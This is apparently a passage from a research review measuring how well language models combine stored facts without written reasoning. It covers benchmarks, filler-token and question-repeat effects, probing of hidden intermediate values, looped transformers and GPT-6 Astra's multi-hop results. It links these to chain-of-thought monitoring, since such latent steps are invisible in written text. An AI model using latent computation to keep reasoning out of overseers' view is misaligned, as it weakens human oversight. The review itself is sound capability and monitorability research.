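| 2 | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1912 (1900 + 12)? | Gerhart Hauptmann |
| 3 | On what day of the month was Hauptmann born? | 15 |
| 4 | Which element has atomic number 15? | Phosphorus |

The model receives all four steps nested in a single question and must begin its reply with the answer. A reply that names Hauptmann first counts as wrong, even if it ends with "phosphorus".

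Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers to keep models from scoring well by guessing. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and the same limit applies to guesses at the intermediate answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is presumably decent at guessing, scored very low on two-hop questions, which suggests that guessing rarely succeeds on them.

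Greenblatt used Claude Opus 4.5 to check that the questions were answerable. The model got 99.7% of the single facts right. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the combined questions correctly, and more than 95% at every chain length. So neither missing facts nor confusing wording can explain much of its failure without written reasoning.

These checks cover only one model, and GPT-4 probably knows fewer of the facts. But missing facts alone would explain its 9.7% score only if it recalled each fact about 31% of the time (0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.097). That rate seems too low for a set built largely on atomic numbers, US states and major prizes.

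Greenblatt acknowledges that the questions are not very diverse. Nearly all of them have a number as an intermediate answer, so the scores may not carry over to questions such as "Who is the mother of this song's singer?"

### The scores

| | Released | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% | At or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% | 7% | At or near chance |
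| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% | 34% | At or near chance |

The Claude and Gemini scores are for prompts with filler tokens, a count from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the count, Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%.

Guessing matters most for the low scores. If a model knows the answer to some questions and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, then:

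share it can really answer = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With *g* at its upper limit of 5%, the two-hop scores become about 5% for GPT-4, 27% for Claude Opus 4 and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. The three-hop scores become zero for GPT-4, 2% for Claude Opus 4 and 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro is the only one of the three that clearly answers three-hop questions.

Greenblatt compared a broader range of models using each model's best score from three kinds of prompt: with filler tokens, with the question repeated five times, or with neither. Taking the best of three noisy scores slightly raises every model's result, which again matters most for models near the guessing rate.

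Frontier models therefore improved a lot between 2023 and 2025, but the table can't show how much of the improvement came from size because the model sizes aren't published.

### How steeply accuracy falls with each hop

Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions, a ratio of 0.57. If a fourth hop reduced the score by the same proportion, the model would answer about 19% of four-hop questions correctly (34% × 0.57). It scored at or near chance instead, so its score fell more steeply from three hops to four than from two to three.

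Another way to see the break is to treat each join between two facts as a separate chance of failure. A two-hop question has one join, a three-hop question has two and a four-hop question has three. If a model knows all the facts and every join succeeds equally often, its two-hop score predicts the others:

| | Two hops, observed | Three hops, predicted | Three hops, observed | Four hops, predicted |
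|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 1% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 36% | 34% | 22% |

Gemini 3 Pro's predicted score at three hops is close to its observed score, and the prediction is also fairly close without filler tokens (21% predicted, 18% observed). GPT-4's extra points at three hops could come from lucky guesses. At four hops, the older models should score at chance, so only Gemini's result conflicts with the rule.

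We would expect a sharp break if a model had enough layers for three lookups but not for a fourth. However, the four-hop questions also differ in kind. Each has to pass through a second number in the middle, such as the day of the month on which a prize winner was born or the number of counties in a state, because a chain without one can have at most three hops, for example from a number to a state to the state's motto. Only two of Greenblatt's ten sample three-hop questions pass through one.

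These numbers are probably hard bridges, much as years were for the models of 2024. Gemini 3 Pro can sometimes use them, since it correctly answered at least two three-hop questions that use a count of counties as a bridge. But the four-hop score still reflects both the longer chain and the harder bridge. Comparing three-hop questions with and without such a number as a bridge would help separate the two effects.

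Greenblatt also lists ten three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly and ten that it got wrong, and sees no strong pattern in them. However, all eight prize questions that the model answered correctly identify the prize by year, while four of the five that it got wrong use the number of the ceremony, such as the 17th Academy Awards. A ceremony number may add a step, because the model might have to work out the year before it can recall the winner. With so few questions, the difference could easily be a coincidence.

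### Extra facts cost less than extra dependent steps

Models are much better at recalling several facts side by side than at using one fact to find the next. Greenblatt tested this with two sets of 300 questions, inspired by a 2023 prediction market on whether models would learn to combine facts. One set asks for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of an element plus the age at which someone died. The other asks which element has an atomic number equal to such a sum.

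| | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

These models can easily name an element from its atomic number, but Claude Opus 4.5's score falls by almost 80 points when it has to do so after the addition. The harder set also leaves out atomic numbers as facts to add, but that shouldn't explain much of the drop, because sums that included an atomic number were about as difficult as the others.

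A model may compute a sum too late in its layers to use it for another lookup. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, read the internal vectors of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, while it added two facts. When the model answered correctly, the sum became readable only in the last layers, just before the answer. If Claude's layers work similarly, Claude could output the sum but would have few layers left to look up an element with it.

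Sums also get harder as they get longer, but more slowly than chains do. Greenblatt had expected an even larger difference. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six facts, it came within 10 of the right total in 75% of cases, although half of the totals were 288 or more. Its wrong totals tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes skipped a number.

Claude Opus 4.5 also did much better when the prompt included a table of all possible facts for each hop. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model can therefore usually follow a four-step chain when the facts are in the prompt. This doesn't show that it has enough layers for four lookups in its weights, because attention can work on several parts of a written chain at once.

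### Why did Claude Opus 4 beat a newer model?

Claude Opus 4 scored higher on Greenblatt's questions than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about six months later. Opus 4.5 knew almost all of the individual facts, so missing knowledge can't explain its lower score.

One reader of the post noted that Opus 4.5 cost a third as much to use and suggested it might be a smaller model. That would fit the evidence from Llama 3 and OLMo 2, where larger models combined more of the facts they knew. But price is a poor guide to size because it also depends on efficiency and competition. Anthropic hasn't published either model's size.

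The difference could also come from pretraining. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models do better without written reasoning when their base model has a lower perplexity. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text. A company can improve a new release a great deal through later training, for example on programming and written reasoning, without starting from a better base model. Such a release would be more useful for most purposes but no better at latent chains.

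Whatever the cause, a model's release date does not reliably predict its latent reasoning ability, even among models from one company. A graph of only the best model from each period would hide reversals like this one.

### Stopping a model from reasoning

Most recent models write out reasoning before they reply, and researchers can't always switch this off. Gemini 3 Pro has no such setting, so Greenblatt used a workaround. It went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models:

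- The prompt included 20 solved examples, which made Gemini much less likely to reason.
- Greenblatt supplied the beginning of Gemini's reply, so that the model would continue with the answer.
- Any response that came back with reasoning counted as wrong.
- The reply could be no longer than 20 tokens.

This could make the score too low, because such prompts are rare in Gemini's training and it may perform worse on them. It could also make the score too high if Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter didn't return the reasoning text. Greenblatt estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that something like this caused a significant overestimate.

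The low four-hop score makes it less likely that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's two-hop score. Suppose Gemini used hidden reasoning on the same share of questions at every chain length and got 97% of those right, about as many as Claude Opus 4.5 did with written steps. A four-hop score of no more than 5% would then limit that share to about 5%. Excluding those questions would lower the two-hop score only from 60% to about 58%.

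This argument would fail if Gemini used its 20 tokens to write one intermediate answer, which would help with two hops but not with four. But longer replies should have helped a model that was writing out intermediate answers, and the scores didn't change substantially when Greenblatt allowed much longer ones.

The method can be fragile in other ways. Some combinations of filler tokens and repeated questions made Gemini reason much more often, so Greenblatt left Gemini out of the graph comparing those combinations. On one question, Gemini consistently reasoned when set to always choose the most likely token, but it answered without reasoning when given a little randomness and repeated attempts. Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, describes the method in more detail.

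Other researchers suppress reasoning in other ways. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, an open-weight reasoning model, an empty, already closed reasoning section, so it went straight to the answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses prompts written for each benchmark and forces replies into a fixed format. The same model could get different scores under these methods, so small differences between studies don't mean much.

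Ordinary changes to the prompt can also affect scores. On sums of two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with no solved examples and the question asked once, and 85.7% with ten examples and the question repeated five times. That 21-point difference is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 on two-hop questions. A low score from a single prompt may therefore understate what a model can do.

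### Later models and open-weight models

Google has since released Gemini 4, but it seems to have no published scores on Greenblatt's questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were tested on newly written questions, so their scores can't be added directly to the table. Astra did answer some chains of four or more hops, so the failure at four hops in January 2026 describes the models of that time and not the current frontier.

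Open-weight models have been scored on other two-hop tests. Recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions in ImplicitHop for which they knew the facts. Brauer and colleagues asked models for facts such as the last letter in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. Without filler tokens, Kimi K2 scored 69% on these questions, DeepSeek V3 61% and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen 3 43%.

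Those figures don't show that Kimi K2 combines facts better than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 46% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions without filler tokens. Finding the last letter of a name requires spelling rather than looking up a second fact about the world. The letter is also easier to guess, because there are only 26 options and some end names much more often than others.

Both studies tested sums of two facts, so these scores can be compared somewhat more closely. In Brauer and colleagues' tests without filler tokens, DeepSeek V3 scored 21%, Kimi K2 27% and Kimi K2.5 39%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher, 64.7%, even with its least helpful prompt. The two studies used different questions, and Brauer and colleagues ran Kimi K2 in a compressed form, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these open models were behind the best proprietary ones.

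### Why GPT-3's results are on a different scale

Two-hop scores from different tests can put models in an absurd order:

| | Test | Two-hop score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | SOCRATES | 7.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (2024) | MQuAKE | 59% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters (2024) | Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Greenblatt's questions | 31% |

The order of these scores mostly reflects differences between the tests. The smallest Llama here scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4 and nearly eight times as high as GPT-4o, but Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed likely shortcuts from SOCRATES, while Liu and colleagues used MQuAKE without removing them.

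The GPT-3 results have the same problem because Press and colleagues used Compositional Celebrities, in which most bridges are countries and some are birth years. Countries are unusually easy bridges, and most of the questions allow shortcuts. In Greenblatt's questions, most bridges are numbers, and direct links should be rare.

The scores also measure different things. Press and colleagues reported the compositionality gap, which leaves out questions whose facts the model doesn't know, while Greenblatt reports accuracy on all questions. Converting one to the other requires the share of questions for which the model knows both facts:

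accuracy = share with both facts known × (1 − compositionality gap)

The conversion makes little difference for Claude Opus 4.5, which has stored nearly all of Greenblatt's facts, but a large difference for a model as old as GPT-3. The formula assumes that a model never correctly answers a question that combines facts when it lacks one of them.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that earlier research found no gain from filler tokens in models released before 2024. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 46% without filler tokens is therefore more comparable to older results than its 60% with them.

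GPT-3 can no longer be tested on the newer questions because OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. BLOOM, an open model of about the same size and period, could stand in for the largest GPT-3 model, but nobody seems to have published such a test. GPT-3 would probably have scored close to the guessing rate, since GPT-4 scored only 9.7% on two-hop questions.

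## Why do extra meaningless tokens raise the score?

Extra tokens probably help because they let a model work on the question at more positions in parallel. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, in which researchers have found intermediate answers at the positions of meaningless dots and numbers. The extra tokens don't let an ordinary transformer carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

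Researchers either add the same filler after every question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, or repeat the question several times. Either way, the model must still answer immediately.

### The effect on chains of facts

Greenblatt tested both kinds of prompt on the chains about elements, US states and prize winners. These are the results for filler:

| | No filler | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|
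| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |

Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score nearly doubled with filler. This is close to the rise we would expect if filler raised the success rate of each join between facts from 46% to 60%, so it doesn't show that filler is especially good for longer chains. Both of Claude Opus 4's three-hop scores are too close to the guessing rate to show much.

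Repeats worked about as well as filler. For the Claude models, two-hop accuracy rose smoothly as Greenblatt added more of either.

### Which models gain

According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), the early models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler tokens than without them. The paper left open whether larger models would benefit.

Greenblatt found in December 2025 that many newer models do benefit. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* covers 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems, which the models had to answer without written steps. A selection of the results:

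| | Neither | Count to 300 | Question five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 3 (235 billion parameters) | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain. Stronger models tend to gain more, but models with the same starting score can gain different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 both scored 20.9% with a single copy of the question. Repeating the question raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 26.1% and left GPT-5.1's about the same.

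Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, while their use of filler improves more gradually. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time a strong high-school student would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Past the threshold, repeats multiply this horizon by about 1.3.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra tokens. On generated arithmetic problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% without filler, 56.5% with filler that counted to 30, 58.7% with a count to 100 and 55.5% with a count to 1,000.

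In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran a similar test on 13 models, with a count to 100 as the filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic, close to Greenblatt's result. Other models gained on only one task. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, gained 7 points on multiplying four-digit numbers but nothing on longer arithmetic expressions. A model that doesn't benefit from filler on one task may therefore benefit on another.

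### Why the gain is puzzling

A model does computation at every token, so filler can help even when it contains no information about the question, as with a count from 1 to 300. The attention part of a layer can copy information about the question to a filler token, and the MLP can then process it there. One commenter on *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, an earlier post, argued that filler should make no difference or do harm because it contains no such information, but overlooked this computation.

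However, the extra computation from filler tokens runs in parallel. At layer 21, a token can read what earlier tokens had produced by layer 20, but nothing from their later layers. If the model identifies John Lennon at layer 20 of one filler token, the next token can use that result only from layer 21 onward, whereas if the model had written his name, it could start a new lookup from layer 1.

In a model with 80 layers, 300 filler tokens add 24,000 layer computations (300 × 80), but the longest chain of dependent steps between the question and the answer is still 80 layers.

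Filler can still help with a question that has several dependent steps if the model has enough layers for them. Such a model may fail a two-hop question because it does the lookups badly. Extra positions could make the first lookup more reliable, or let the model finish it in an earlier layer and leave more layers for the second. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly on chains of stored facts.

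### Possible explanations

The extra positions may act as working space. Without filler, the model has to recall the facts, combine them and prepare its answer at the last few tokens. With filler, it can keep different intermediate results at different positions, where they are less likely to interfere with each other.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model might also use filler tokens to consider several candidate answers at once, though they call this explanation speculative. They trained Qwen 3 by rewarding correct answers given after filler. The training made the model more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, but hardly improved its accuracy on a single attempt. This result is consistent with the model considering more candidates at once, but it could also come from its answers varying more between attempts.

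Repeats may also help because, in a second copy of "Mozart's mother's spouse", the model can process "mother" with "spouse" already in its context. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested this kind of explanation, and it might explain why weaker models gain more from repeats than from filler.

The extra text might instead work as a cue that the question is hard or that accuracy matters. Greenblatt tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 by changing what the prompt said about the filler:

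| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Promises filler for extra processing, but contains none | 45.8% |
| Contains filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Contains filler and calls it a distraction | 51.1% |
| Contains filler and says it gives extra space | 51.1% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the filler rather than the description. Dots and placeholder Latin text worked about as well as counting, so the gain probably doesn't come from a special cue in the numbers.

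Some gains may have nothing to do with the model working on the question. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen 3 multiply numbers without solved examples in the prompt, and blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. The filler tokens could no longer receive the numbers, but the gain remained. Filler might have helped here by changing how the model spread its attention or by moving the answer to a later position.

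The type of filler also matters more for Qwen 3 than for Claude. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen 3's multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. In the related Qwen 3.5, lists of animals or fruits reduced multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model stopped answering in the required format. So filler can change how a model responds to a prompt as well as how much it can compute.

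### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results inside two large open-weight models. They first confirmed that filler helps these models:

| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One stored fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two stored facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in the name of a capital or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
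| Linked equations given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations. The third task is the closest to a two-hop question, because the model must identify an unstated name before it can find the letter.

Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks. Tokens in that position can't attend to the question. This suggests that filler has to receive information about the problem to help here, unlike in the Qwen 3 multiplication test.

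Attention measurements fit this explanation. Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 forms its answer directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, that fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while 13–18% went to the filler tokens. Those tokens attended to the question, so the filler passed information from the question to the answer.

Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the vectors at each filler position. When DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number was clearest at the first few filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had usually recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

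A readable number doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that differed only in one fact, such as silicon's atomic number plus 62 and oxygen's atomic number plus 62. They then replaced the KV cache entries for the filler tokens in one run with those from the other. The KV cache stores information about earlier tokens that later tokens can attend to.

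With 100 dots, the swap raised the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler therefore affects the answer, but usually doesn't determine it alone.

Some positions mattered much more than others. In a test with 50 dots, swapping the whole filler region raised the other answer's rank by 70 places. Swapping only the 12 positions where the first number was readable raised it by 65 places, while swapping the remaining 41 raised it by 12. This is strong evidence that the model stores particular facts at particular filler tokens and uses them.

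The linked equations help with the puzzle about depth. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position, and adding filler kept that layer order but spread the values across many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the usual single-pass computation more positions to use, rather than replacing written reasoning.

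Brauer and colleagues also recovered hidden values without knowing them in advance. They collected the most prominent tokens from the filler positions and asked another language model to guess what the first model had been computing. The best model they tried for this identified the intermediate values in 82–94% of correctly answered examples, including the names of cities and elements that linked one fact to the next. This matters for safety because the written text would reveal none of these steps. But they chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, and a plan or an intention might be much harder to read.

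### Filler tests on GPT-6 Astra

Filler still helps some much stronger models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests from September 2026 in which OpenAI's model had to give its answer as the first token of its reply. The table shows the change in percentage points from adding a count of each length:

| | Without filler | To 10 | To 100 | To 500 | To 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
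| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash calculations | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Strategic scheming, numeric answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

The 12-point gain removed more than half of Astra's errors in mathematics. The interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 responses, so written reasoning is unlikely to explain the gain.

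The losses on the scheming questions were largest with the shortest filler. If the extra computation itself were harmful, more of it should have done more harm. The prompts with filler also contained an instruction about the filler, which may have changed how Astra approached these questions. With only 106 questions, the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Astra scored 100% on a multi-hop lookup task without filler, so filler couldn't raise its score. Subramani tested harder chains of stored facts in *GPT 6 Astra can do a lot of multi hop reasoning*, but also without filler. It is unknown whether filler would let Astra answer even longer chains.

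The limit on dependent steps may not apply to every new design. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that in some models that reuse their layers, a token's early steps can read the results of an earlier token's late steps. Extra tokens could then add dependent steps as well as parallel work. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra's cache works, so we can't assume that Astra's gains come only from parallel work.

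### Comparing models fairly

A no-CoT score depends on how many filler tokens the model gets between the question and the answer. On two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4 by 29 points whether both models get filler or neither does. If only Claude gets filler, the lead shrinks to 15 points. On three-hop questions, giving both models filler increases Gemini's lead from 13 points to 27.

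Even the order of two models can change. These are Greenblatt's results on generated arithmetic:

| | Neither | Count to 100 | Question ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's score may have fallen with filler because it is hard to stop the model from reasoning, and Greenblatt marked responses with reasoning as wrong. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 11 points from filler on the same kind of problem in Baherwani and colleagues' tests. The two models' ranking with filler is the reverse of their ranking with either of the other prompts.

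Filler also makes progress over time look faster, because older models can't benefit from it. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy is 50 points higher than GPT-4's when Gemini gets filler, and 36 points higher when it doesn't. The smaller figure better measures how much models have improved at combining facts when they must answer straight after the question.

The larger figure may be more relevant to safety because models in ordinary use often process many tokens between receiving information and acting on it. They can also produce filler themselves. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler as instructed in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots and to 46% when it counted to 25.

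## Do models that reuse their layers manage longer chains?

Small models that reuse their layers can combine facts that ordinary models can't, and they can sometimes follow longer chains than any they saw in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be the most capable example. It answers some five-hop and six-hop questions without written reasoning. Astra reportedly reuses its layers, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and better training could also explain its results.

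### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer runs each token's vector through the same layers two or more times, instead of once, before it outputs a token. Researchers also call this recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Its 23rd step uses the weights of layer 1 again, its 24th uses those of layer 2, and so on up to step 44. In general:

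vectors after loop *r* + 1 = *f*(vectors after loop *r*)

effective depth = *L* × *R*

Here *f* is the whole stack of *L* layers, and *R* is the number of loops.

A model with 44 separate layers would need about twice as many parameters in its layers but do about the same amount of computation per token. Looping therefore adds serial depth without adding room for facts. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping hardly changed how much a model of a given size could memorise but improved results on multi-step mathematics.

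### Why a second loop could help

In the "Imagine" example, an ordinary model identifies John Lennon in its 20th layer, too late to use the fact about his marriage, which is stored in its 10th. A 32-layer model that runs through its layers twice reaches the 10th layer again at step 42, after it has identified Lennon.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter for longer chains. Assume that each fact is in one layer, chosen at random, and that the model can use a bridge entity as soon as it reaches the layer with the next fact. It then needs another loop each time the next fact is in an earlier layer than the last one. The table gives the share of chains it could complete:

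| | One loop | Two loops | Three loops | Four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three hops | 17% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 4% | 50% | 96% | 100% |
| Five hops | 1% | 23% | 78% | 99% |

A second loop raises the four-hop figure from 4% to 50%. Doubling the number of separate layers would leave it at 4%, because the facts would still be in a random order. The real advantage of looping should be smaller, since ordinary models can keep copies of a fact at several depths. A looped model may also fail to use the bridge entity in the form that the first loop produces.

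### Tests on invented facts

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared looping with extra layers directly. They trained small transformers on the same kind of invented data as Wang, Yue and colleagues, then asked two-hop questions made up entirely of held-out facts, which the training data had included only on their own. An epoch is one run through the training data:

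| Model | Result on facts never combined in training |
|---|---|
| Four layers, run once | Failed completely |
| Eight separate layers, run once | Never rose above zero |
| Four layers, run twice | Learned in about 7,000 epochs |
| Four layers, run four times | Learned in about 2,000 epochs |

The eight-layer model had the same effective depth as the four-layer model that ran twice, so depth alone can't explain the difference. The eight-layer model could identify the bridge entity in these questions but couldn't carry out the second lookup. Zhang and colleagues traced the same failure to upper layers that had never learned the facts. In a looped model, the layers that learned a fact as the answer to a single-fact question run again, so the fact is available for the second lookup.

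The looped models still needed very long training. The version with four loops memorised its training data within roughly 100 epochs, then learned to combine facts it had seen in other combinations, and only later learned to combine the held-out facts.

Kohli and colleagues also trained models on increasingly long chains, adding the next length once accuracy reached 95% on new questions of the current one. Running more loops at test time let the models answer longer chains than any in their training data. An ordinary model can't do this because its depth is fixed. However, too many loops made the predictions worse, which the researchers call overthinking, and this limited the length of the chains the models could answer.

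Looping doesn't always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a looped model that fitted all its training facts and two-hop questions after 3,000 epochs but was much less reliable outside the training distribution. The bridge entity was available before the second loop, and the shared layers could recall every individual fact, so where the facts are stored can't fully explain the remaining errors. The paper therefore tests whether making the bridge more like an input token helps. Zhang and Chen's experiments suggest that it can, at least when training rewards only the final answer.

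Looping can also have drawbacks. According to Kohli and colleagues, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) pretrained looped and ordinary models of the same effective depth on the Pile, a collection of text with 250 billion tokens. The looped models had a stronger bias towards reasoning but were worse at memorising facts and predicting text, as one would expect if they had the same depth but fewer parameters. For questions about stored facts, the weaker memorisation works against the stronger reasoning bias, because a model can't combine facts that it hasn't stored.

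### Looped language models

Ouro is a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the Ouro models match ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. In controlled experiments, the advantage came from using knowledge better rather than from storing more of it.

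Ouro makes a prediction after each of its four loops, so researchers can see what the later loops add. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) examines these predictions on short puzzles about four people, four boxes and four colours. The prompt might say that Bob has box D and that box D contains blue, then ask what colour is in Bob's box. Guessing would score 25%.

| Two-hop accuracy | After one loop | After three loops |
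|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion (24 layers) | 58.3% | 93.8% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion (48 layers) | 65.3% | 99.5% |

The models answered at least 95% of the matching one-hop questions correctly after one loop, so the later loops mainly helped with combining.

Mu and Wang then investigated what the later loops change. In attention, a vector called the query determines which parts of the text a token takes information from. They copied the last token's queries from the third loop into the same layers of the first loop. Among the first-loop errors that the third loop had fixed, this corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries copied from a different puzzle corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected from guessing.

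To check whether the copied queries simply contained the answer, Mu and Wang copied them between puzzles in which the same person had different boxes. Suppose Bob has box D in the first puzzle and box A in the second. After receiving queries from the first puzzle, the models most often gave the colour that box D had in the second puzzle (45% and 48% of cases). They gave the first puzzle's answer in 13% and 8% of cases. The later queries therefore seem to direct the search to the bridge entity, as the theory predicts, although the larger model also often followed the position of a line in the prompt.

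These results have limited bearing on stored facts, because the prompt contained everything the model needed. On more natural questions, copying queries also worked less well in the larger model and did not work in the smaller one. The first-loop score does not show what an ordinary model of the same size would achieve, because Ouro learned to rely on four loops and its training put less pressure on it to finish the task in one. The ordinary models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt.

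### GPT-6 Astra and the airport question

In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 handwritten prompts. Most were chains of facts, and Subramani instructed the models to give the final answer as their first token. Each model ran each prompt at least 20 times, giving 540 samples per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any sample.

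The most informative question asks for a chemical element. The model has to work through these steps:

1. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
3. The national capital farthest down the Danube is Belgrade.
4. Belgrade's international airport bears the name of an inventor.
5. The inventor's surname has a certain number of letters.
6. That number is the atomic number of the element.

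Subramani also asked shorter versions that start further along the chain:

| Question starts from | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew, so its answers must depend at least partly on the earlier steps. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could guess the inventor without working through the geography. If Astra had relied only on that clue, it should have done equally well on all four versions.

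The largest drop comes from replacing "Ulm" with "the birth city of Albert Einstein". Astra almost certainly has Einstein's birthplace stored, since it is well known, so the drop more likely occurs because the extra lookup delays all the others. Going from Ulm to the Danube causes only a small drop, perhaps because the two names are so closely linked that the model hardly needs a separate step. That eight-point drop could also be due to chance.

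Factors other than chain length also matter. Another question asks for a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra always answered correctly and Sol never did. Subramani then replaced "sake" with a description of the national drink of the country whose flag has a red disc on a white field. Astra still scored 100%, and Sol scored 5%. These added steps may be easy because the flag, the country and the drink are so commonly associated with each other.

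Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with roughly two to three for Sol. Subramani also notes that the hop labels in the graphs may be off by one.

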